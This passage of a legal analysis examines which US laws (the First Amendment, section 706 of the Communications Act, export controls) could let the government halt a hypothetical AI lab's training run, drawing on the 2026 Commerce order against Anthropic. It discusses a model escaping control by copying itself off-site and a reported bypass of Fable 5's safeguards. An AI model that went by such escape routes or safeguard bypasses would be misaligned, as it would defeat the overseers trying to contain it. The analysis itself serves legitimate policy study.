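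A fourth case has made the law less favorable to developers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let a 3D printer make a working pistol, and New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to unlicensed residents. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled unanimously for the state in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that a company must show that the particular use a law restricts involves expressing ideas. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to music because a musical score can't carry out a task by itself. She also noted that nobody has a right to rob a bank, even though doing so might teach someone how.

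Defense Distributed lost partly because it had not explained which of its files expressed anything. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision therefore also helps companies that can show their code is expressive. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code needs any further sign of expressiveness, and New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, 2026. The justices had not yet decided whether to take the case.

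### Numbers that nobody can read

This doctrine is hard to apply to model weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with each other, whereas nobody writes the weights or discusses them number by number. The weights are instructions to a machine, and researchers still largely can't explain how they work.

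Mark and Scher support this by comparing weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*. But as Krause points out, the court expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence of how people used it to communicate. The Second Circuit treated object code and source code alike when programmers shared them, so being hard to read doesn't by itself rule out protection.

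Their argument is easier to answer when the weights are published. Researchers release weights so that others can study, test and modify them, which is a form of scientific communication even if no one reads the numbers directly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported the 1990s encryption challenges, argues more broadly that software conveys ideas and know-how, and that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption did.

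This reply works for a university laboratory that posts its weights, and it would probably satisfy even the Third Circuit's test. It gives little help to Brazos, which keeps its weights from other researchers as a trade secret and so can hardly say that it uses them to communicate. Brazos would have a stronger claim for the training code and research papers its engineers write, but a halt order does not need to restrict either.

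### Whether a model's answers are speech

The best-known ruling on whether AI output is protected speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. A Florida mother had sued a chatbot maker over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count. But she left the question open and let the company assert its users' right to receive speech.

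Scholars disagree about whether AI outputs are protected speech. Mark and Scher think courts will protect a model's answers as the speech of the person using it, and won't treat the model as a speaker with its own rights. They draw on cases about listeners' rights, including a 1965 ruling that protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. The law professor Peter Salib argues that outputs are not protected speech, because no human means to say what the model produces.

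Mark and Scher's position seems more likely to prevail for ordinary use. If someone drafts a campaign leaflet with Brazos's model, a court would be reluctant to let the government ban the drafting because software helped. The argument is much weaker for the research agents, because no person directs most of what they write, and much of it is commands to other computers, which *Corley* leaves unprotected.

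### Whether an order to stop computing regulates speech

Even if a model's answers are speech, turning off the chips may not restrict speech in a way that concerns the First Amendment. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials closed an adult bookstore because prostitution took place there. The Supreme Court saw no First Amendment problem. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the state was acting against the prostitution and would have closed any other business where it occurred.

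The government would compare Brazos's data center to the bookstore. It would say that it is closing the building because of a dangerous activity inside, and that the loss of future answers is a side effect.

Brazos would point to *Minneapolis Star* (1983), where the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. A government can burden speech by targeting the materials people need to produce it, and Brazos would call chips the paper and ink of AI. It would also quote a 2011 Supreme Court opinion that described the "creation and dissemination of information" as speech. Krause read that remark as an aside that did not decide the case.

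The bookstore seems the closer comparison for the training run and the research agents, because the danger in Texas would be the same if the successor only controlled machinery and never wrote anything for the public. Brazos's comparison fits the public service better, because that service produces text for customers.

### What the government would have to prove

If halting the training run doesn't regulate speech, the First Amendment requires no special justification. A cautious judge might instead assume that speech is involved and apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland*. Under that standard, the government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the order must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

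Preventing the loss of control of a dangerous AI system would easily count as an important interest, if the government had evidence of the danger. The second condition depends on how broadly officials write the order. If they stopped the successor's training and the agents but left the current public service running, Brazos's customers would lose almost nothing. Shutting down everything would raise the question Beeler asked about WeChat, whether a narrower measure would have worked.

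The reasons officials give for the order also matter. An order based on what the system might do, such as escape or attack a network, is unrelated to anyone's message. But if the president's stated fear is that the model will provide weapons instructions or spread propaganda, the order targets the content of its answers. Judges could then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. An order aimed at weapons instructions might still pass that test, but one aimed at propaganda almost certainly would not.

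Brazos would have another argument if it had publicly criticized the administration, because the government may not punish a company for its opinions. Judges disagreed about such a dispute in Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits against the Pentagon. In August, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's measures against the company were illegal (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A few weeks later, in a parallel case, a divided D.C. Circuit panel found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither case settled whether Claude's answers are speech.

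Officials would take the greatest risk if they also forbade Brazos's researchers to publish what they had learned. Mark and Scher call such a ban a classic prior restraint, in which the government stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional and allow them only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The government might be able to prove that publishing one specific technique for building a dangerous system poses such a threat, but it would be much harder to prove this about everything Brazos's staff know. A judge who objected to the ban on publishing might also be more skeptical of the rest of the order.

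## Does section 706 cover data centers and cloud services?

Section 706 probably covers the fiber-optic link between Brazos's data center and the internet. It may cover the servers that pass messages to and from customers, but it probably doesn't cover the chips used for training. An engineering failure in Texas would not let the president use the power even over the link, because the president must first proclaim that there is a war or a threat of war.

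A president who had run into IEEPA's limits might still find section 706 attractive because it requires no foreign threat or foreign interest in the property and has no exception for information. The First Amendment would still apply, and it would help Brazos more against an order to close a communication line than against an order to stop training.

### The two closure powers

The U.S. Code prints the section under the heading "War powers of President". Subsection (c), which covers radio, applies once the president proclaims an actual or threatened war, a public disaster or any "other national emergency", so an AI emergency would be enough. The president may then close any station for radio communication. The same power covers devices that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz, but only if they are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

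Subsection (d) covers "any facility or station for wire communication", which sounds much more like a data center. But the president must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". The subsection just before it lists disasters and other national emergencies. Congress omitted those words from (d), so a judge is unlikely to read them into it. The power expires six months after the war or threat ends.

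Under either subsection, the president can also have equipment removed or put the facility under the control of a government department.

Under either subsection, the president only has to consider the closure necessary for national security or defense. The closure does not have to address the danger that the president proclaimed. At least on the text, a proclaimed threat of war with one country would give the president power over wires throughout the United States, including Brazos's, even if that country had nothing to do with Brazos. IEEPA forbids using an emergency declared over one threat to address a different one.

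Subsection (d) requires a proclamation that a state or threat of war exists, so government lawyers could not rely on the 2026 conflict with Iran alone. The national emergency over Iran that presidents have renewed since 1979 is not such a proclamation. It provides a basis for economic sanctions.

Congress reserved the right to end the wire power early by concurrent resolution. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), the report on the bill that created subsection (d), explained that such a resolution would not have to go to the president. Skipping the president is the defect the Supreme Court found in *Chadha*, so Congress probably can't use this method today. The Communications Act also provides that if one part is invalid, the rest stands, so the president would probably keep the power, and Congress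 would need enough votes to override a veto to end it.

The government owes just compensation when it uses or controls a facility. The president sets the amount, and an owner who rejects it receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. The section provides no compensation if the president only closes a facility. Closing Brazos's link would therefore cost the government less than taking it over, and Brazos would have to base any claim for its losses on the Constitution's protection of private property.

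Brazos could be fined more than the $5,000 set for a corporation that disobeys an order. A later sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. § 3571, raises the maximum fine for most federal crimes whose own statutes set a lower one. For a crime that carries up to a year in prison, a corporation can be fined $200,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is more. $200,000 is small compared with the cost of a large training run, but a fine based on Brazos's gains might not be.

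### From ship radios to telephone lines

The radio power is older than the Communications Act. Under the Radio Act of 1912, licenses let the president seize or close stations "in time of war or public peril or disaster", according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*. President Wilson relied on the 1912 act during the First World War to put all radio stations under the Navy, writes the law professor David Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*

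Wilson took control of telephones and telegraphs at midnight on July 31, 1918, and put the postmaster general in charge. He acted under a separate authority, a joint resolution that Congress had passed two weeks earlier. That authority lasted only until the peace treaty, but the radio power survived in later laws. A Hoover-era document in the American Presidency Project quotes the radio power in almost the words that Congress used again in 1934.

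In June 1941, as another war approached, Charles Fahy wrote the Justice Department opinion *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States*. He advised that subsection (c) allowed the president to take over radio stations, or just to stop them from sending messages that endangered national security. Fahy found no similar statute for cables. He thought the president could probably control them as commander in chief, but recommended legislation "to put the matter beyond doubt".

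Congress passed that legislation in January 1942. The House committee reasoned that a single message might travel partly by radio and partly by wire, so controlling only one would not work. It also noted that the military might not have time to negotiate with each of the several thousand independent telephone companies. The committee denied that the government planned to run the communications system in general. It wanted a power the president could use "in particular instances".

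In 1951, Congress extended subsection (c) from stations to other emitting devices that might help with navigation, because an enemy could steer by a radio signal whatever the signal was for. The phrase about a navigational aid comes from this amendment, and this history matters a great deal to the argument that the subsection covers computers.

### Whether any president has used it

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed*, a recent commentary by the telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce, claims that no president has used any of section 706's war powers since 1934. Bullock and colleagues make the same claim about subsection (c).

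The wartime record contradicts them. On December 10, 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed an order that cited the section and gave its powers to the Defense Communications Board, a committee of military and civilian officials. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Prescribing Regulations Governing the Use, Control and Closing of Radio Stations* (1941), let the board choose stations for the armed forces or other agencies to use, inspect or close. By the following March, the board had issued an order under which the Navy would take over coastal and marine relay stations, according to the Heinl Report (1942), a radio trade newsletter.

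Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9089* (1942) gave the board the new powers over wire facilities as well. The order limited closures to cases essential to national security and the conduct of the war, and it left owners and managers running their businesses unless the board decided otherwise. President Truman revoked both orders in February 1947. He used the section again in December 1951, two months after Congress amended it, to issue *Executive Order 10312*, which provided for emergency control of radio stations.

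The commentators would be right to say that the section has been used little in modern times. The office of Representative Anna Eshoo of California wrote more carefully, in a summary, that presidents have not used these powers "in modern history". Bullock and colleagues are also right that using them against AI would be unprecedented. The wartime orders show that the section can support closing particular private facilities, but those facilities were plainly parts of the radio and wire networks.

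### What counts as wire communication

The act defines "wire communication" as the transmission of writing, signs, signals, pictures and sounds of all kinds by wire, cable or a similar connection (47 U.S.C. § 153). The definition includes facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission", such as receiving, forwarding and delivering communications. Roosevelt's 1942 order adopted the act's definitions, so the board used this definition when it controlled wire facilities.

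The government could make a respectable argument from these words. Brazos's data center receives questions by cable, forwards them to the right machines and delivers the answers. Brazos could not object that it isn't a telephone company, because the House committee's reasons for the new power in 1941 included the thousands of miles of wire owned by companies in other businesses. Matthew Conaty, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, said in GBH's *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025) that terms such as "carrier" and "radio station" now have meanings well beyond what the drafters had in mind.

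Brazos would focus on the word "incidental". A telephone exchange exists to carry messages, and its switches, power supply and building all support that work, whereas the cables at Brazos support the computing. Banks, hospitals and factories also depend on their data connections, but few people would call a hospital a facility for wire communication. If a data connection were enough to qualify, the president could close almost any workplace during a threat of war. Results like that lead some justices to apply the major questions doctrine.

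Old cases on wartime takeovers would help the government less than they seem to. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), which arose from Wilson's seizure of the telephones, the Supreme Court refused to examine whether the president had abused his discretion. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law explains that courts in that period were extremely deferential. But the Court distinguished an abuse of discretion from "a want of power", and Brazos would argue that the president has no power over its chips. The government could use the case to defend a proclaimed threat of war or a judgment that a closure was necessary, but the case would be of little use in deciding what a wire facility is.

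### From the street to the chips

The arguments become clearer if one follows a customer's question into the building.

It arrives over a fiber-optic link. Fiber carries light instead of electricity, but it is still a cable that transmits signals between two points, and the House committee wrote that "wire" included cables. If the president had made the required proclamation, an order to close this link would be an ordinary use of subsection (d). The president could direct the order to the company that operates the link, even if Brazos refused to cooperate. Subsection (d) would also apply if Brazos owned the link.

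The question then reaches the servers that run the public service. Some of them check the customer's account, pass the question along and send back the answer. The definition fits these servers fairly well because they receive and deliver communications. The computers that work out the answer are harder to include, because their work is closer to composing a telegram than to sending one. The government might reply, correctly, that telephone exchanges also use computers, but those computers route messages and do not write them.

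Subsection (d) does not depend on whether a service is an "information service" or a "telecommunications service". It refers to wire communication, and an information service still reaches its customers over wires. This matters because Brazos might cite a January 2025 ruling in which the Sixth Circuit held that broadband companies provide an information service. Under that ruling, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could not regulate them as common carriers, the legal category for telephone companies, and had to give up its latest rules on net neutrality (equal treatment of internet traffic).

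The ruling matters more for subsection (a), which lets the president tell carriers during a war to prioritize essential communications. Conaty's article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that a president could use this power to slow data centers. Since the ruling, a company that only provides broadband has a good argument that it is not a "carrier subject to this chapter". In any case, lower priority would slow Brazos's traffic to the outside world but would not affect the training run.

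The government's most interesting argument concerns the cables that connect the chips to each other inside the building. A large training run depends on chips constantly exchanging results. Those exchanges are signals that travel by cable from a point of origin to a point of reception, so the definition, read literally, covers them. An order closing the cluster's internal network would stop the run even if the section did not cover the chips themselves.

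One problem with this reading is that it also covers the wiring in an elevator or a car. The opening section of Congress' *The Communications Act of 1934* (1934) describes the act's purpose as regulating "interstate and foreign commerce in communication by wire and radio". Signals that travel a few meters between racks in Texas are not obviously part of that commerce. The government could cite subsection (d), which refers to "any" facility within the jurisdiction of the United States, but a judge would probably expect Congress to be clearer if it meant to include the wiring inside a machine.

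Distributed training would change this analysis. If Brazos split its run between Texas and Oklahoma, the chips would exchange results over an interstate cable, which is wire communication in the normal sense. The president could close the cable, and the run would stop until Brazos rearranged it to fit on one site. Splitting a run across sites makes it harder to detect, but it would also make the run easier to stop under section 706.

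The chips have the weakest connection to the definition because they calculate rather than transmit. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit considered the FCC's broadcast flag rule, which would have controlled what television sets could do with programs after receiving them. The court held that the FCC's general authority over wire and radio communication did not extend to receiving equipment when it was not engaged in transmission. The ruling concerned the FCC's powers and does not bind a judge in Texas, but it interpreted the same definition. A chip adjusting the successor's weights is much like a television set that has already received its program.

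What officials can remove depends on whether a judge looks at these parts separately. If the whole data center counts as one wire facility, the president can order "the removal therefrom of its apparatus and equipment", including the chips. If only the link and a few servers count, officials can remove only those. The second reading seems more likely because the definition requires deciding which equipment is incidental to transmission.

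### Could a computer be a navigational aid?

Bullock and colleagues suggested another route, through subsection (c). They thought it could conceivably let the president close or seize data centers that run AI systems capable of aiding navigation, and that the subsection's definition of a "device" might cover most of the computers used for AI. They were unsure whether courts would allow it. This route has the advantage of requiring only a national emergency, with no threat of war.

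Computers meet half of the test in subsection (c), because their chips and wiring give off weak radiation, some of it within the range the subsection covers. But the device must also be suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress was concerned with signals that an enemy could steer by, and a data center's emissions are too faint for that at five miles.

An AI model can help with navigation in a different sense, by planning a route or identifying a location from a photograph, which seems to be what Bullock and colleagues had in mind. But that reading makes the statute's five-mile distance hard to explain. It makes sense to ask whether an aircraft can use a radio beacon from more than five miles away, because the beacon's signal has a range, but route-planning software has no range. The limit also appears in a list of radio frequencies, which makes it even more likely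 that Congress meant the range of a signal.

The first part of subsection (c) is broader. It lets the president suspend or amend FCC rules for any device capable of emitting electromagnetic radiation, whether or not the device could help anyone navigate. The FCC already limits stray signals from computers to prevent radio interference, and a lawyer might propose tightening those limits until no data center could meet them. Subsection (g) makes that difficult, because the president cannot amend the rules in ways the FCC has no authority to. The FCC probably could not use interference rules to stop computers that cause no interference.

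Subsection (g) is also an obstacle to a licensing system for AI, which Bullock and colleagues thought subsection (c) might conceivably support. The president could create one by amending FCC rules only if the FCC had authority to license AI. Otherwise, the president would have to threaten closures, and those threats would be credible only if the closure power covered the data centers.

Brazos may have some equipment that subsection (c) clearly covers, such as a satellite dish that provides backup internet access. The president could shut down the dish in an ordinary national emergency, but the main fiber link would keep working.

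### What closing the link would accomplish

Suppose the president proclaims a threat of war and orders Brazos's fiber link closed. The public service immediately stops for everyone who depends on that data center, and researchers working from home lose their connection to the cluster.

The training run can continue because its data is already stored in the building, its chips communicate over internal cables, and its checkpoints go to local disks. Engineers on site can supervise it. The research agents can also keep working if they are in the same building as the training run. If they are elsewhere, closing the link would cut them off from the successor they are trying to improve, though they could continue other research on their own chips.

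Still, closing the link might be useful to officials. They fear that Brazos will lose control of its model, and a model cut off from outside networks cannot easily copy itself to servers elsewhere. The closure would also prevent anyone from sending the weights out over the link. An employee could still carry them out on a portable drive, so officials would need guards at the doors and another legal basis for searching people. They would also have to find every other connection, including mobile phones that could serve as modems.

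Isolating the cluster would reduce the danger, but Brazos could still make a more capable model. If the president let the company reconnect after a month, that model might be finished.

The government might achieve more under subsection (d) by taking control of the facility instead of closing it. Officials in control of the network could allow emergency calls and block everything else. They could also turn off the chips, but only if a judge accepted that the whole data center was a wire facility. The government would then owe Brazos compensation.

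### The "kill switch" dispute

Congress argued about a similar problem in 2010 while considering how the government should respond to a major cyberattack. Senator Joseph Lieberman and two colleagues introduced a bill that would have let the president order emergency measures for the country's most important private networks. Critics said it would give the president an internet "kill switch". The Center for Democracy and Technology worried about authority to "shut down or limit Internet traffic on private systems", according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010).

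Lieberman answered that the president arguably had that power already, under section 706. In a statement published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, he called the existing power a sledgehammer and compared his bill to a scalpel. The bill would have required the least disruptive measure available. The measure would have expired after 30 days unless the president extended it, and Congress would have had to approve any extension beyond 120 days.

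In its report on the bill, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs repeated that the president could "shut a network down". But it doubted that section 706 allowed anything milder, such as blocking one malicious piece of traffic, or that the president could give orders to companies outside the communications sector, such as a power plant. A senior Department of Homeland Security official had told the committee only that the government "may" have authority under section 706 and other laws.

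The committee's second doubt is a serious problem for an order against Brazos, whose main business is computing. The first seems weaker. Fahy concluded in 1941 that a president who could take over a radio station could also take the smaller step of blocking particular messages. Subsection (d) likewise lets the president close or take control of a wire facility. Courts have become much more protective of speech since 1941, so an order to block particular messages would face a First Amendment challenge, but it would not fail because the statute lacks a milder option.

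CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, pointed out that Lieberman's bill did nothing to limit the section 706 power he described as too blunt. A president would have had both that power and the express emergency power in the bill. Opderbeck recounts that later versions of the legislation dropped the express emergency power and left section 706 as it was.

The debate rested on the doubtful assumption that section 706 lets the president shut down the internet. In an article summarized by Georgetown Law, Laura West calls that conclusion hasty and argues that existing laws are wholly inadequate for quarantining or isolating computers in an emergency. The government would want to do something close to that at Brazos, and the wording of subsection (d) largely supports West, except for the cables that connect the computers to the outside.

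The dispute returned in July 2012, when President Obama signed Executive Order 13618 on emergency communications. The order assigned most of the powers in section 706 to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who could use them once the president had made the necessary proclamation. James Harper of the Cato Institute told The Washington Times (2012) that the order extended section 706 to the internet. But an executive order cannot expand a statute, so the 2012 order did not change whether subsection (d) covers internet cables, and a new order could not add AI chips if the subsection doesn't already cover them.

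### Bills to narrow the section

In 2020, a bipartisan group of Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden and Representatives Tulsi Gabbard and Thomas Massie proposed the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, which would have removed part of section 706 (MeriTalk, 2020).

Rep. Eshoo's bill would have kept the powers but made them much harder to use. Her office's summary, *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, acknowledges that a president might need them one day. It adds that nobody can shut down the whole internet, because it has no center, but that section 706 could allow the president to order internet providers to cease operations indefinitely.

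Under the bill, the president could act only against an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means. According to a longer summary by Rep. Eshoo's office, the president would have to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours, or the order would lapse. It would also lapse 48 hours after the notice unless three-fifths of each house, including at least a quarter of the minority party, approved it. The leaders could extend the deadline if Congress could not meet in time. The government would have to compensate customers as well as providers, even for a closure.

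The bill went to committee in October 2020 and died there, according to LegiScan's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act of 2020* (2020). In the April 2025 GBH interview, Conaty said he knew of no current movement to reform the section.

Eshoo wanted to prevent a president from silencing critics, and her safeguards are well suited to that, but they would have made the section even less useful against Brazos. If a president had closed the company's link at 9 p.m. on a Friday, he would have had to notify Congress by 9 a.m. on Saturday. Unless Congress approved, he would have had to let Brazos reconnect by 9 a.m. on Monday, and the training run could have continued all weekend while the link was closed.

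## What did the government use when it acted against an AI company in 2026?

The government used export-control law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use two of its models, and within hours the company switched both off for everyone. Commerce needed no emergency declaration and did not have to find a foreign interest in Anthropic's property. But the order only controlled who could use or receive the models. Anthropic could keep training new ones, so the same order would not stop the most dangerous work at Brazos.

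### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Officials soon heard through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

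Commerce's letter reached Anthropic on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

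On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos again, while Fable stayed offline. The partners were American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and the letter also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, and he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

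Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter. The company says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

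The government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI agreed, apparently without receiving a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyber weapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

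Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested older models of its own and some competitors' models. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report.

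If those tests are right, blocking Fable took very little away from attackers. The government still had some reason for concern, because only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled humans. A small bypass might reasonably make officials worry about a large one. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, thinks the dispute depends on what a control is for. Regulators can restrict only models that give an adversary something new, or they can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. Anthropic's defense works only under the first approach. Officials could defend the second on the grounds that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, but that approach would cover nearly every leading model,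 and Commerce sent its letter to only one company.

Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. If this fear was the real reason the government acted, it would have given the government a much better legal argument than a bypass found by Americans at Amazon.

### A license requirement for one company

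The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before goods, software or technology leave the country. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an engineer can export it by sending an email abroad.

The regulations also cover releases inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country, they treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule applies to a Brazos researcher on a work visa, but not to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

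The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license from now on. This is faster than publishing new export rules, as Commerce usually does. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concerned particular buyers, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

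Lutnick cited two provisions, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a license for any item the regulations cover if there is an unacceptable risk of it reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce benefited from the words "any item" because model weights were not on its control list.

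Neither provision fits the order closely. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, and it is hard to see how it justifies requiring a license for a customer in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services would want a model with Mythos's reported abilities, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide license requirement on that risk. The act requires Commerce to consult other agencies and notify the public before using the emerging-technology provision. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), House members asked whether Commerce had done so for the two models.

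### Whether using a model releases it

The order depended on the idea that a person who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received an export. Commerce had never enforced that idea.

Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible. The regulations already covered intangible technology, the deemed-export rule applied to foreigners inside the country, and "is informed" letters let Commerce act overnight. Model weights fit the definition of technology best, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein suggested that the government could reach customers by treating some of the model's answers as technology, such as those containing information needed for a cyberattack. Commerce would then have to justify banning all answers on the grounds that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch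 the dangerous ones.

He wrote this on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's text made his theory harder to apply because it imposed a license requirement on the two models by name, without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build.

The Harvard Law Review essay, which came after publication, therefore concentrated on whether access to a model "releases" it, and found that this reading stretches the term considerably. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, which a brief look at an item or merely potential access to it may not do. Fable's users see no weights, architecture or source code. Commerce had also published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes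 that the industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website when the letter went out.

The government's best reply is that a model can be distilled, or copied by training another model on its answers. With enough access, distillation can eventually reveal much of what the weights contain, and Anthropic has itself complained about Chinese laboratories doing this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backward from object code to something like the original source code, though the process is slow and difficult, and the deemed-export rule still leaves object code out. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chat with Fable one.

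The two analyses agree more than the words "plausible" and "strained" suggest. Both treat direct access to the weights as a release of technology, and both doubt that ordinary use counts as one. The government had a good argument for applying the order to Anthropic's foreign engineers, but a poor one for taking Fable away from the public.

Congress seems to have had the same doubt. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a judgment that Commerce lacked this power. The bill is fair but not conclusive evidence of a gap, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt, and one house cannot settle what an existing law means. Commerce has meanwhile gone further on its own with its November rule on remote access.

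### Why not IEEPA?

Officials who wanted to act on June 12 had good reasons to choose export controls over IEEPA. A cabinet secretary could sign an export-control letter alone and in private. IEEPA would have required a declared emergency, a foreign threat and a foreign interest in Anthropic's property. A transfer needs only a foreign recipient to count as an export, and Anthropic had many foreign recipients.

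IEEPA's exception for information would have been another obstacle, because Anthropic's customers were paying for text that crossed borders. The export-control act has no such exception, but its regulations exempt published software, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic might have been able to use this exemption. That argument seems weak because Anthropic keeps Fable's weights secret, so the hundreds of millions of people who could use the model could not download it.

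The essay also points out that the Treasury office that runs sanctions under IEEPA has no close equivalent to an "is informed" letter. The difference is smaller than it seems, because Treasury can freeze a company's assets without warning and a president could sign an IEEPA order in an evening. The main things Commerce avoided by using a letter were publicity and having to explain itself.

It is unknown how closely a court would have reviewed the letter, because Anthropic complied instead of suing, and its customer Legion LegalTech dropped its suit before any judge ruled.

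Unlike IEEPA, export controls require Commerce to find an export. That is easy when a company has foreign customers. But a training run on leased foreign chips exports nothing, so IEEPA is the better law in that case.

### The same letter at Brazos

If Commerce sent Brazos a letter tonight naming both its current model and the half-trained successor, Brazos could not send either model's weights abroad and would have to keep its foreign researchers away from them. It might also have to suspend its public service for everyone, as Anthropic did. These results would be useful, and the restrictions on the weights would be fairly easy to defend in court.

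The training run would continue, because the chips in Texas would adjust the successor's weights without releasing anything to a foreigner. American engineers and permanent residents could supervise them, and the research agents could keep working as long as only those employees handled the results. The letter also would not stop Brazos from copying its latest checkpoint to another American data center. Lutnick's order covered "in-country" transfers, but in the export regulations that phrase means a new user or a new use within a foreign country.

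Losing its foreign researchers might slow Brazos down a lot, particularly if they led the project. But Rozenshtein warned in June that a control on weights could shut out some of the people needed to fix the danger, and at Brazos those might include the engineers who best understand how the model could escape. The order would also be less sweeping inside Brazos than it was for Anthropic's customers. Anthropic switched its models off for Americans too because it couldn't tell which users were foreign, whereas Brazos would know which of its staff are on visas and could exclude only them.

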